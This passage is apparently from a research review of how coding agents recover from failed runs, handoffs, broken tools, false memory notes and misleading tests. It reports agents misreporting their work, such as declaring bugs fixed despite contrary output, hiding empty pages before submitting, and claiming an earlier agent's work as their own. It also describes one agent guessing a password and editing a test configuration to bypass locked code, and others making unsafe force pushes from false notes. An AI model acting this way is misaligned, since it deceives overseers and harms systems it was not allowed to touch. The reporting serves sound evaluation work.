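In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for the full record. They switched models partway through runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a cheap and an expensive model from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, or GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol). The switch came at one of seven points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the first model's usual run length. They always carried over the edited files and varied what else the second model received. The table gives the share of tasks solved among those where the switch took place.

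| | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Expensive model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Switch, files and full record | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch, files and first model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Switch, files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

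When the expensive model takes over a run, inheriting the files lowers its solve rate, and inheriting the record lowers it further. Opus solved 79.2% of tasks from scratch, 72.4% when it inherited Haiku's files, and 69.2% when it also inherited the record. Sol's solve rate fell by 4 points with the files and by another 12 with the record. The record's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the drop are 1.3 to 5.0 points for Claude and 9.2 to 15.4 points for GPT.

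The damage was greater when the cheaper model had worked longer before the switch. Opus with the full record trailed a fresh Opus run by 7.3 points after earlier switches and by 11.9 after later ones. For Sol, the gaps were 11.4 and 19.9 points.

Discarding everything and starting over was often better than continuing. Continuing from Haiku's full record cost an average of $1.61 per task. Stopping Haiku at the same point and starting Opus afresh would have cost $0.90, including Haiku's wasted steps, with a solve rate 10 points higher. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper ($0.36 against $0.51), but its solve rate was 16 points lower. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by adding up separate runs of the two models.

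In the opposite direction, Haiku and Luna did 4.7 and 5.6 points better, respectively, with the expensive model's record than with its files alone.

This asymmetry partly explains why the log helped in *Handoff Debt*. The three models in that paper are of similar size, so none was taking over from a much weaker one. Devstral solved the fewest tasks when given only the files and gained the most from Qwen's log, much as Haiku gained from Opus's record.

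The prompts also differed. KC and Budathoki presented the log as another agent's history and told successors to verify it. Ganz and colleagues presented the full record as if it were the receiving model's own earlier conversation. Adding a notice that a different model had done the earlier work raised Opus's success only from 69.3% to 70.5%. The notice contained no instruction to check anything, so the effect of an instruction to verify remains unclear.

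Both studies interrupt runs at preset points, whether or not the work was going well. Recovery-Bench instead starts from a weaker agent's failed runs. Li and colleagues report that more context from the failed attempt can hurt. This finding agrees with the results for Opus and Sol.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) covers more kinds of work, with interrupted runs on Terminal-Bench, τ-bench's customer-service tasks and AppWorld, using GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Interruption lowered average success across the three benchmarks from 41.7% to 28.0%, but we can infer little about coding in particular from that average. A summary alone beat a summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 settings. Chance would produce at least that many wins about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak support for shorter handoffs.

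*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well an agent finds out what happened and how well it continues the work. A structured handoff helped all six tested models find out what happened and helped most of them continue. The models that were best at finding out what happened were not the best at continuing.

### Locating the damaging step by replay

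Restarting helps only if someone knows when to do it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, take a failed run and resume the same agent from successive points in it, many times from each point. They then count how often it succeeds. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, including the files and the record, and let $B$ be the limit on steps. The chance of success from that point is

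$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

$V$ starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and is zero at the end of a failed run. The drop at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, so the drops over a failed run add up to the starting value. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

Here is a failed run on the page bug, with invented chances of success.

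| Step | What the agent did | Chance of success afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.80 | |
| 1–3 | Found `page_count` and reproduced the bug | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Wrote `items // size + 1` | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Ran its script on 101 results, saw 6 and declared the bug fixed | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Tried 100 results and saw an empty sixth page | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 7 | Hid empty pages in another function and submitted | 0.00 | 0.30 |

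Most of the drop in the agent's chance of recovery happens at step 5, when it declares the bug fixed. A person reading this run would probably blame step 4, where the wrong formula appears, or step 6, where the problem becomes visible. But when the agent resumes just after step 4, it often tries 100 results next and corrects itself. After step 5, it rarely looks at the formula again. The empty page at step 6 raises its chances slightly because it sometimes leads the agent back to the formula.

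To resume a run from a given step, Shen and colleagues rerun the recorded commands in a fresh container and compare each result with the original. If any result differs, they discard the run. Otherwise, the agent receives its own recorded messages up to that step and continues with the steps it has left. The researchers reconstructed 70 of 94 runs, and the other 24 printed values that changed between executions.

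Estimating the chance of success precisely takes many continuations. With only eight, an agent with a 0.80 chance of success and one with a 0.70 chance will usually both succeed five to seven times. The researchers therefore start with eight continuations at widely spaced points, look more closely wherever the estimate falls by at least 0.25, and raise the number to 32 on both sides of the largest drop. They consider a run unrecoverable when they are 95% confident that the chance of success has fallen below 0.15 and stays there. Each failed run took 331 continuations on average.

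The method can locate a loss only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, and 47 runs remained after reconstruction. They also built curves for 60 failed runs by a second open-weight agent.

The researchers used the Qwen curves to test the common shortcut of having a language model read a failed run and name the first mistake. Four OpenAI models named a step in 162 cases. Only 7 of those were the decisive step, and in 107 the measured chance of success did not drop. GPT-6 Astra also flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator with a software background flagged one in just 1 of the 10. But when the researchers checked ten steps that the annotator had labeled in failed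 runs, the chance of success did not drop at five of them.

A mistake that the agent usually corrects barely lowers its chance of success, so a judge can be right that a step was wrong even when the curve stays flat. The check can also miss a small drop because it used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, so 107 is probably somewhat too high. The labels are still a poor guide to when to restart. In the invented run, a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is better than continuing after step 5 if the fresh attempt's chance of success exceeds 0.20. Restarting at points chosen this way raised expected success from 44% to 57% in Shen and colleagues' calculation, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at a judge's label lowered success by 3 to 8 points.

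### Whether a correct repair still works

A recovery chance of zero means that this agent no longer recovers, although a better one might. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a test that does not depend on any agent's ability. They replay a failed run up to a given point, apply the known correct actions from there and check whether the run reaches the target state. The decisive step is the earliest change after which the correct actions no longer lead to that state.

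On τ-bench, only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contain a step that put the goal out of reach. The share is about 2% for the retail tasks and nearly 40% for the airline tasks. In the other failures, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped.

On a coding task, the natural counterpart is to apply the reference repair after each step, which could mean two things. One is to apply the project's accepted patch to the files as the agent left them. A patch replaces specific lines, so it fails if those lines have changed. In the invented run, the patch fails at step 4 because `items // size` has become `items // size + 1`, so the agent counts as having lost the task at that step. It would also count as having lost the task if it had written `math.ceil(items / size)`, which is correct, because that changes the old line too.

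The other way is to replace every file that the accepted patch touches with its repaired version. That works after every step of the invented run, so the agent never loses the task, even just before it submits. Only damage outside those files, such as a harmful edit to another module, could make the repair fail. On a task where agents often rewrite the right lines badly, the first way could count nearly every failed run as beyond repair and the second almost none. The first way would also count a task as lost after any SWE-Touch edit that stops the accepted patch from applying, although an agent could undo the edit by restoring a few lines.

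Replay also exposes a weakness in human and automated labels. When replay can't confirm any step of a failed run as decisive, Naagarajan and Streif follow the convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, then matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on their test sets. When replay can confirm the decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance. A tool for locating mistakes can therefore score well on such labels without learning anything about why runs fail.

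### Submitting after a visible failure

Some runs go wrong at the very end, when the agent sees evidence of failure and submits anyway. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do at that point. The researchers collected SWE-agent runs on GPT-4o in which the agent ran a check, received errors or other signs of trouble, and submitted its patch. They had o4-mini compare the patch with the accepted fix to confirm that the agent had wrongly believed the bug was solved. They then cut the record just after the last output and asked a range of models for the next action.

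In one of the original runs, on a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the bug produced rows of probabilities that were all zero. After its edit, the agent ran its script and some rows were still all zero. The agent then wrote that every sample now had non-zero probabilities, deleted the script and submitted.

The judge, again o4-mini, gives 2 points to a model that recognizes that the bug remains and takes a useful next step, such as another edit or test. A model that notices an error but dismisses it gets 1 point. In the example for that score, the agent's own edit makes a script crash with an index error, but the agent calls the error unrelated and submits. A model that believes the bug is fixed, or moves straight to cleaning up and submitting, gets 0.

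Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0 in 18.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 31.1% and GPT-4o mini in 40.4%. The other models with complete results fell between 23.8% and 37.7%. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0 in 7.0%, but its result is incomplete because some of the histories were too long for it.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. In a sample of 160 cases from the whole benchmark, o4-mini's scores matched human scores 75.6% of the time. The benchmark also takes flawed histories from two sets of web tasks, so the rates may not describe coding alone.

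The test also stops after one action. A model that responds to a failed check by opening the right file gets full marks, even if it would then have written another wrong fix and submitted it. Resuming the run from the same point many times and letting it continue to the end, as Shen and colleagues do, would show how often the better next step leads to a correct patch.

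## Broken builds, failing tools and outdated workspaces

Only some faults in an agent's tools or environment produce an error message. If the disk becomes read-only while an agent is fixing a bug, its next edit fails and the error message gives the reason. If a colleague changes another part of the codebase, or the agent's notes about the project are out of date, its commands may all run without errors.

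In recent experiments, agents nearly always recovered from brief tool failures, but they were much worse at stopping when a failure was permanent. In the clearest test of a silent fault, one false note in an agent's memory led to unsafe actions in 42.7% of cases.

### Tools that fail for a moment

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, planted twelve kinds of fault in 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Two of the faults are temporary. In one, a single Git command fails. In the other, the sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the agent's commands) rejects two calls and then works again. Eight models attempted every task under each fault, once with ordinary tools and once with an extra `escalate_to_human` tool, which makes 816 pairs of runs for each fault.

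Calling the extra tool ends the run and files a ticket describing the problem and the help the agent needs. Despite the tool's name, nobody steps in to fix the environment, and the hidden tests score whatever patch the agent has saved.

| Condition | Solved with ordinary tools | Solved with `escalate_to_human` added |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| One failed Git command | 61.5% | 60.9% |
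| Two failed sandbox calls | 60.0% | 59.1% |

Neither fault made a measurable difference. With ordinary tools, the sandbox failures led to six fewer solved runs out of 816, which is well within chance. The scores are slightly too high because Chen and colleagues ran the fail-to-pass tests but not the pass-to-pass ones.

The Git result is weaker evidence than the sandbox result, because an agent can fix a bug without using Git and never encounter the fault. In a later experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a program that automatically retried failed Git commands was triggered in only 15 of 102 runs. The sandbox fault, by contrast, hit every run in the main experiment, always at steps 4 and 5.

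Two failed calls are also a mild test, so the result is weak evidence about longer outages or failures late in a run. Jarmak argues that a claim about recovery should state the software configuration, the workload and the timing of the fault, and cites a 2024 study in which the effect of a fault varied from one failure to the next.

In the sandbox condition with the extra tool available, agents gave up and delivered empty patches in ten runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. All ten runs failed. A temporary outage at first gives the same error as a permanent one, so these agents couldn't be sure another call would work, but trying would have taken one step.

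In all ten runs, the failure first appeared in the file editor. Terra gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where that happened, and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. In another 14 runs, the two models encountered the failure in the editor but carried on. They tried the editor again in four of these runs and solved the task in three. In the other ten, they edited the files through shell commands and solved the task in five.

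With the extra tool, Terra solved eight fewer tasks in the sandbox condition and five fewer in the Git condition. None of the ten surrenders happened in the Git condition, so part of the drop is probably chance.

### Failures the agent cannot fix

Six of the planted faults are permanent, such as a full disk or source files that the agent has no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs with ordinary tools, agents collected enough evidence to show that they needed outside help, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more calls, and 34.0% carried on until the 80-step limit. They could have stopped honestly, because the ordinary submission tool lets an agent mark its work as unverified and explain why.

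In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library that reads database queries. The source folder belonged to the administrator account, and the agent could not write to it. By step 13 it had seen enough to know this. At step 69 it tried to guess a password, and at step 74 it altered a test configuration file so that the tests would run a substitute for the locked code. It reached its step limit at step 80. On the same task with the extra tool, the model filed a ticket at step 43.

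Adding the tool cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with at least one unsafe request, such as guessing a password or reading protected credentials, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool may have reduced unsafe requests by ending runs earlier, which left less time to make them.

In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five of the permanent faults, and a script removed the fault whenever the agent filed a ticket. The agent then continued with its remaining steps. In one version, a monitoring program also reminded the agent of the evidence it had seen and offered a partly completed ticket.

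Without the reminders, the agent asked for help in 83 of 510 runs and solved the task in 39 of them. With the reminders, it asked in 217 runs and solved the task in 111. It never solved a task before the script had removed the fault. After a repair, it succeeded about half the time, close to its 50.3% on a larger set of undamaged tasks. Most of the harm from the permanent faults therefore came from the agent not asking for help.

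Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) also shows a difference between errors an agent can fix and errors it can't. The company, which sells datasets for AI development, used a language model to classify about 4,000 errors that arose naturally when eight models attempted 99 tasks from its own coding benchmark. The models recovered from 85% of errors in using commands, such as a wrong option, but from only 35% of network errors. They recovered in 16% of the 38 cases where an agent could not find a server's address.

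These figures are Snorkel AI's own, and its post doesn't report that people checked the labels. The errors weren't planted, so the models met different ones. Snorkel AI concludes that recovery separates successful runs from failed ones, because models recovered from 95.0% of errors in successful runs and 73.5% in failed runs. Some of that gap is expected, because a run can't succeed unless the agent gets past every error that affects the result.

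### Missing packages and broken builds

A limited search found no study that breaks a build, a package or a merge partway through a coding run and counts how often the agent repairs it. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their agents can't undo the damage. In one condition they remove an outside package the project needs and block every way of reinstalling it. In another they restrict access to the folder of installed packages, so the agent can edit the code but can't run the tests.

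They report solve rates on these tasks only for Qwen3-Coder-30B. With a package missing, it solved 46 of 90 tasks (51.1%), about the same as its clean score. Ten other runs failed during setup, before the agent did anything. With the package folder restricted, it solved 19 of 50 tasks (38.0%), but there is no separate clean score for those 50.

The hidden tests run in a healthy environment, so an agent can pass them without repairing its own. These scores therefore measure whether it can write a correct fix when it can't run the code. On the page bug, for example, an agent could still write the correct formula. The missing-package result suggests that being unable to run the code does little harm to this model's performance on fairly small bugs, though the samples are too small to rule out a difference of several points.

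*Update from Hell* (2026) tests whether agents can upgrade a package and repair whatever the upgrade breaks, so the agents expect trouble from the start. Li and colleagues used damaged machines from Terminal-Bench that contain an earlier agent's failed work, so nobody planted the fault. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that returns to saved checkpoints when installing a project goes wrong. In one case, an error appeared while the agent was setting up test tools, but an earlier step that prepared the packages had caused it. A test that plants a build fault would need to measure noticing the error separately from finding its source, because the error message can point to the wrong place.

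### Code that has moved on

Two developers can break a program without either making an obvious mistake. Suppose an agent is rewriting `page_count(items, size)` while a colleague changes every call in the project to pass a third argument. If the edits are in different files, Git can merge them without reporting a conflict, but the agent's function still accepts only two arguments, so every call crashes.

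Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, call an agent out of sync when its picture of the project, $B_k$, differs from the project's actual state, $S_k$, at time $k$. The agent recovers when it finds the change it missed and its picture matches the project again.

Guo and colleagues build each test case by taking the current version of a real project and replacing one function with an older version from its Git history that makes tests fail. The rest of the project is already up to date when the agent starts, and nothing changes while it works. In one case from requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, the old function takes two arguments and the current one takes four. With the old version in place, 131 tests fail and 196 pass.

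The evaluation uses 300 cases from 21 projects and gives the agent up to 30 turns. Guo and colleagues measure recovery in five ways. The success rate is the share of cases in which the tests pass with the same results as the project's current code. Localization accuracy is how often the agent identifies the right file or function, and the conditional success rate is the success rate in the cases where it did. The assistance-seeking rate is the share of turns the agent spends asking a collaborator for help. Efficiency compares the turns and money the agent used with its limits.

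The collaborator is a language model that has the history of the change and the correct solution. The table gives each model's results averaged over the two halves of the benchmark. The outdated function is in the tested code in one half and in code that the tested code imports in the other.

| Model | Found the function, alone | Solved, alone | Found the function, with collaborator | Solved, with collaborator |
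|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | 16.3% | 53.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 35.0% | 7.3% | 37.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.0% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 1.0% | 21.3% | 1.3% |

All seven models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. DeepSeek V2.5 repaired at most 21% of the functions it found, even assuming that it had found the function in every case it solved. That is far below the repair rates that Hariharan and colleagues found on Breakpoint. An agent in Breakpoint restores behaviour that a function used to have, whereas an agent in SyncMind must work out what the newer code expects of the function. The 30-turn limit may also have left too little time for the repair.

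Access to the collaborator raised success by 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points, but no agent spent more than 4.86% of its turns asking for help. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini full written instructions at the start, it solved 86.3% of cases, compared with 4.0% alone. The instructions explained how to fix the function, so this result shows only that the model could carry out a repair once somebody had worked it out.

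Claude's gain of 5.5 points is the largest, but it is uncertain. Its percentages can't come from 300 cases, but they match 51 and 61 successes out of 181. If the sample was 181, the gain is ten more successes, which chance could easily produce.

Every case in the evaluation makes at least one test fail, which gives the agent a warning. Guo and colleagues' method can also produce cases where the code behaves differently and the tests still pass, but they left these out. It is therefore still unknown how often agents notice that their understanding of a project is outdated when no test fails.

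### False notes from earlier tasks

Many agents store notes between tasks, such as which branch to use or which Python version a project needs. A note can become false even if the code the agent is working on doesn't change.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with an outdated record, `branch_is_protected = false`. The project has since protected the branch, so nobody is allowed to overwrite its history. The agent trusts the record and proposes a force push, a command that replaces the branch on the server with the agent's own copy and can erase other people's commits. With a correct record, it would have opened a pull request for others to review. The agent's reasoning is sensible given the record, and nothing in its context contradicts the record.

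Peng and colleagues measured the harm by running GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding-agent tasks three times, changing only one record in its memory. The agent should act in 125 of the tasks and stop in the other 25. A result counts as correct only if the agent did the right thing without breaking a safety rule.

| The record | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
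| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent needed the information in it. Asking a person to approve each action eliminated unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of tasks ended correctly. Prompting the agent to check the current workspace was not enough either. In a separate comparison on 150 cases with false records, the prompted agent checked the workspace in 105, finished 42.0% of the 150 correctly and took unsafe actions in 15.3%.

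Before a risky action, Peng and colleagues' system tests which stored records the decision depends on by removing or changing one at a time and asking the model to plan again. If the proposed action changes, the system checks that record against the project or asks the developer, stores the correction and has the agent make a new plan. In the branch example, it would look up the protection setting, change the record to `true` and let the agent choose a pull request.

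With the false records, this system was correct in 93.3% of cases and took no unsafe actions. That is better than the plain agent did with correct records, so some of the gain must come from the extra checks rather than from repairing the false record. The researchers also designed the benchmark, put a single false record in each case, simulated the developer's answers and told the system which facts it could look up. An agent in ordinary use would face several doubtful records at once and might have no reliable way to check them.

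There is some evidence that the problem occurs outside experiments. A language model reviewed 100 real coding sessions and found 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. After a check of the cited messages and their order, 40 remained.

A false note can also harm every later task that relies on it. Blocking one bad push protects the branch that time, but the agent will read the same note the next time it publishes. Peng and colleagues tested 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and files between tasks but keeping the stored notes. The agent completed 1.0% of the later tasks correctly and safely when the false note was left in place, and 92.7% when their system had corrected it during the first task.

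## How test results help or mislead the repair

A passing test can mislead an agent as badly as a false note can. Suppose an agent has changed the faulty line in the page bug to `items // size + 1`. Its script for 101 results prints 6, as the issue requires, but the new line is wrong for 100 results, which the script doesn't test. To catch the mistake, the agent has to run a test that covers the faulty case and change its plan when that test fails.

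The agent can run the project's own tests, any tests that an earlier agent left behind and any that it writes itself.

### A passing test run on unfinished work

In one SWE-Residual run, Gemini-3.8-Flash had to add an encryption package to one-dump, a Go project, starting from an earlier agent's attempt that failed 11 hidden tests. Li and colleagues report that it inspected the inherited changes, ran the package tests, saw them all pass and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files. In its closing message, it claimed the work as its own, writing "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

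Gemini passed all 11 of those tests from a clean start, so it could do the task. The reference solution changes `encryption/encryption.go`, which the earlier agent had not changed. Gemini edited that file in its clean run but not when it inherited the earlier agent's work. Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash inherited the same state and also left all 11 tests failing.

The passing tests were probably accurate about the code they covered. Inherited states include any tests the earlier agent wrote, and an agent that misses a requirement is unlikely to write a test for it. Li and colleagues don't say who wrote the one-dump tests, but tests from before the request could hardly cover a feature nobody had built yet. Either way, the tests can pass whether the feature is complete or partly missing.

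*To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of code execution in automated repair, suggests that an agent's own tests often pass during repairs that ultimately fail. In a group of failed SWE-bench repairs, the agent's tests had passed at least once in 81.2% of the failures for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. The study classes a bare "all tests passed" message as feedback that doesn't help locate a fault, along with errors that stop the code from running.

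These percentages describe failures only, but they limit how much an agent can learn from a pass. Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks and sees its own tests pass in every success and in 81.2% of its failures. The chance that its work is correct after a pass is

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.812} = 0.742$$

The agent's passing tests raise the chance that its repair is correct from 70% to 74%. If its tests passed on every wrong repair as well as every correct one, the chance would stay at 70%.

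A failing test that runs the right code can be much more useful. *ExecCritic* (2026), which generates tests and feeds the results back to a repair agent, describes a bug in the documentation generator Sphinx. Sphinx displayed a parameter's type incorrectly, and the agent first changed an unrelated parser. The generated test then failed and showed the malformed text, which led the agent to the fault in `docfields.py`. Its new patch passed the official tests, which used a different kind of bracket than the generated test but ran the same parsing code. The agent never removed its unnecessary first edit, which did not make any test fail.

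### How many tests agents run

In SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues found that among the sampled runs in which the agent acted against the last planted edit, successful and unsuccessful runs both had a median of one test command after that edit. This fits the idea that a test helps only when it reaches the fault, in which case the number of tests should be a poor predictor of success.

GLM 5.1 and GPT 5.5 each ran about four tests after the last edit, but GLM 5.1 acted against the edit in only six of its ten runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in eight of its ten runs, though it ran relatively few tests. These differences are uncertain because each model had only ten runs.

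The published examples show that the number of test commands is a poor measure of how useful the testing was. GLM 5.1 solved the Django database bug with two test commands without the planted edit, but used three and failed with it. Only a test that renamed a record outside the default database could have exposed the planted lines. GLM 5.1 instead ran the existing tests for that part of Django to check that it had broken nothing.

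Equal counts don't prove that testing is useless. An agent may run more tests because it is already struggling with the repair, which would hide a real benefit from testing. A median of one also leaves little room for a difference.

The failure audit also doesn't show that agents test well enough. Tan and colleagues attributed few failures to poor testing, but they had instructed the labeling model to choose a specific code defect whenever one was visible. If an agent left a planted line in place because it never ran a relevant test, the model labeled the retained line as the cause.

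### Error messages the agent doesn't act on

Even when a failure is visible, the agent has to act on it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,794 runs (610 successful and 1,184 failed) on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then human annotators read the complete runs and decided every label. Two people labelled each failed run independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

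In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error that led to the failure, the lock-in point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and learned of the problem at step 23, when a Git error showed that the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

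Errors were common in successful runs too, and 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one. Successful and failed runs received error signals at similar rates (74% and 72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% and 37% must be shares of the runs that received a signal, since only 74% of successful runs did. On that reading, about 68% of all successful runs and 27% of all failed runs received a signal and responded before lock-in.

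An agent might fail less if it paid more attention to errors, but the study can't establish this because it only observed runs, and several other things could produce the same gap.

The biggest problem is timing. Only failed runs have a lock-in point, so a successful agent has its whole run to respond, while a failed one has only the steps up to lock-in. The first visible sign typically came about four steps after that point, too late for even an immediate reaction to count. In the website run, nothing that GPT-5 did at step 23 could count, because the annotators had placed lock-in at step 6. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the 37% excludes runs where the first sign came after lock-in. If it includes them, part of the gap comes from late signals rather than inattentive agents.

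Lock-in is also judged in hindsight. It means only that the agent did not recover afterwards, so recovery may still have been possible. GPT-5, for example, could perhaps have moved its finished pages into the repository at step 23.

As with Snorkel AI's figures, some of the 92% follows automatically from success. Task difficulty could also contribute if easier tasks produce clearer error messages.

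The study's other findings suggest that agents need to do more than respond to errors. Acting on an unchecked assumption caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause, while misreading output caused 4.4% and ignoring contrary evidence caused 4.1%. In 24% of failed runs, agents recognized that something was wrong but mostly kept repairing the wrong cause after lock-in. These repairs took up 39% of all steps after lock-in. In another 28% of failed runs, agents mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result.

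Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an outside observer could catch failures as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. For runs in which the agent had overlooked a requirement, including the requirements raised the figure from 3% to 22%. These failures look like normal work to anyone who doesn't compare it with the request. The unfinished encryption package in one-dump is the same kind of failure, since every command Gemini ran succeeded.

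Researchers could measure how much an agent's response to an error message matters by saving a run at the step where the message appears and resuming it many times, with the message hidden in half of the continuations. If agents succeeded equally often without the message, it would have made no difference to the outcome. Adding an instruction to investigate the error would then show whether agents fail because they don't try or because they can't find the cause.

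### When the agent receives a failure report

Other studies start by giving the agent a report that something is broken, then measure how well it uses the report. *FeedbackEval* (2025) compares four kinds of report on 394 Python tasks. It gives the model a faulty function, a description of what the function should do and some surrounding code. The 3,736 faulty versions come from mechanical changes to the code, errors inserted by GPT-4o mini and wrong solutions that models had written.

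The four kinds of feedback would give the model very different information about the page bug. If the faulty line is `items // size + 1` and a test requires 5 pages for 100 results, test feedback would show that the function returned 6, which gives the model a failing input and the size of the error. Compiler feedback comes from pylint, a linter, which would miss the wrong formula but report a missing `math` import. For the third kind, GPT-4o mini plays a human reviewer and comments in ordinary language. Simple feedback is only a general request to repair the code.

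The benchmark measures only the repair step, because the task gives the model the faulty function and even simple feedback shows that the code is wrong. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeats the study, extends it to Java, and concludes that the design of the feedback matters.

#### Finding the commit that broke a test

Running a failing test on several versions of the code can also help locate a fault. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from large patches in which an agent broke tests that used to pass. Its system splits each patch into a series of small commits and checks that the project's tests still load after each one. `git bisect` then runs the failing tests on a version in the middle of the series, discards the half that can't contain the fault and repeats. With eight commits, three rounds are enough to find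 the one that caused the failure.

Two repair agents each tried to fix 453 broken patches, three times per patch, and four more agents each tried a sample of 150 once. Every agent received the failure information. In half of the comparison, the agents also received the commit history and the result of the search.

| Model | Broken tests fixed, without history | With history | Fixed with nothing else broken, without history | With history |
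|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 32.8% | 39.7% | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 41.2% | 49.4% | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 35.3% | 41.3% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 62.7% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.0% | 79.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.7% | 79.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |

With the history, every model fixed the broken tests more often, but most of them also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed the broken tests in 70.7% of its attempts without the history and 79.3% with it, but it also caused new failures more often, in 43.3% of attempts instead of 34.0%. As a result, it did not make more successful repairs (75 of 150 without the history and 73 with it, a difference well within chance). GPT-6-Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so these scores probably understate what it can do.

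A case from pydantic-xml, a library that reads XML files, shows how an agent can fix one test and break others. The original agent had added a call to `consume()`, which marks a piece of the file as processed but also empties it. The call came before the code that reads the contents, so a test failed. In one attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted the call. That test then passed, but three others failed because the parser reported the processed pieces as unexpected input. In an attempt with the history, the commit message explained the purpose of the call, and Qwen3-Coder-Next moved it after the code that reads the contents. All the tests passed.

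Commit messages can also lead an agent to doubt correct tests. In poethepoet, a tool for running project commands, the original agent had deleted code that adds line breaks to the help text, and eight tests correctly failed. The generated commit message called those line breaks "redundant". In one attempt, Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but it kept returning to the message and asking whether the tests should change instead. It ran out of steps without editing anything.

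The result of the search may explain much of the benefit. Histories from two other methods, given without that result, raised the two main models' success rates by 0.5 to 1.9 points, while the full system raised them by 4.4 and 5.2 points. But the histories also differed, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the system's parts separately.

#### Passing a diagnosis to a second attempt

A report can also cover the agent's own failed run. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that records a run, diagnoses why it failed and writes instructions for a second attempt. The instructions list what to revisit, what to do there, what result to check for and when to stop. For a failed repair of an online service, for example, the instructions were to compare two port numbers, correct any mismatch, repeat the failed request and submit only after it succeeded.

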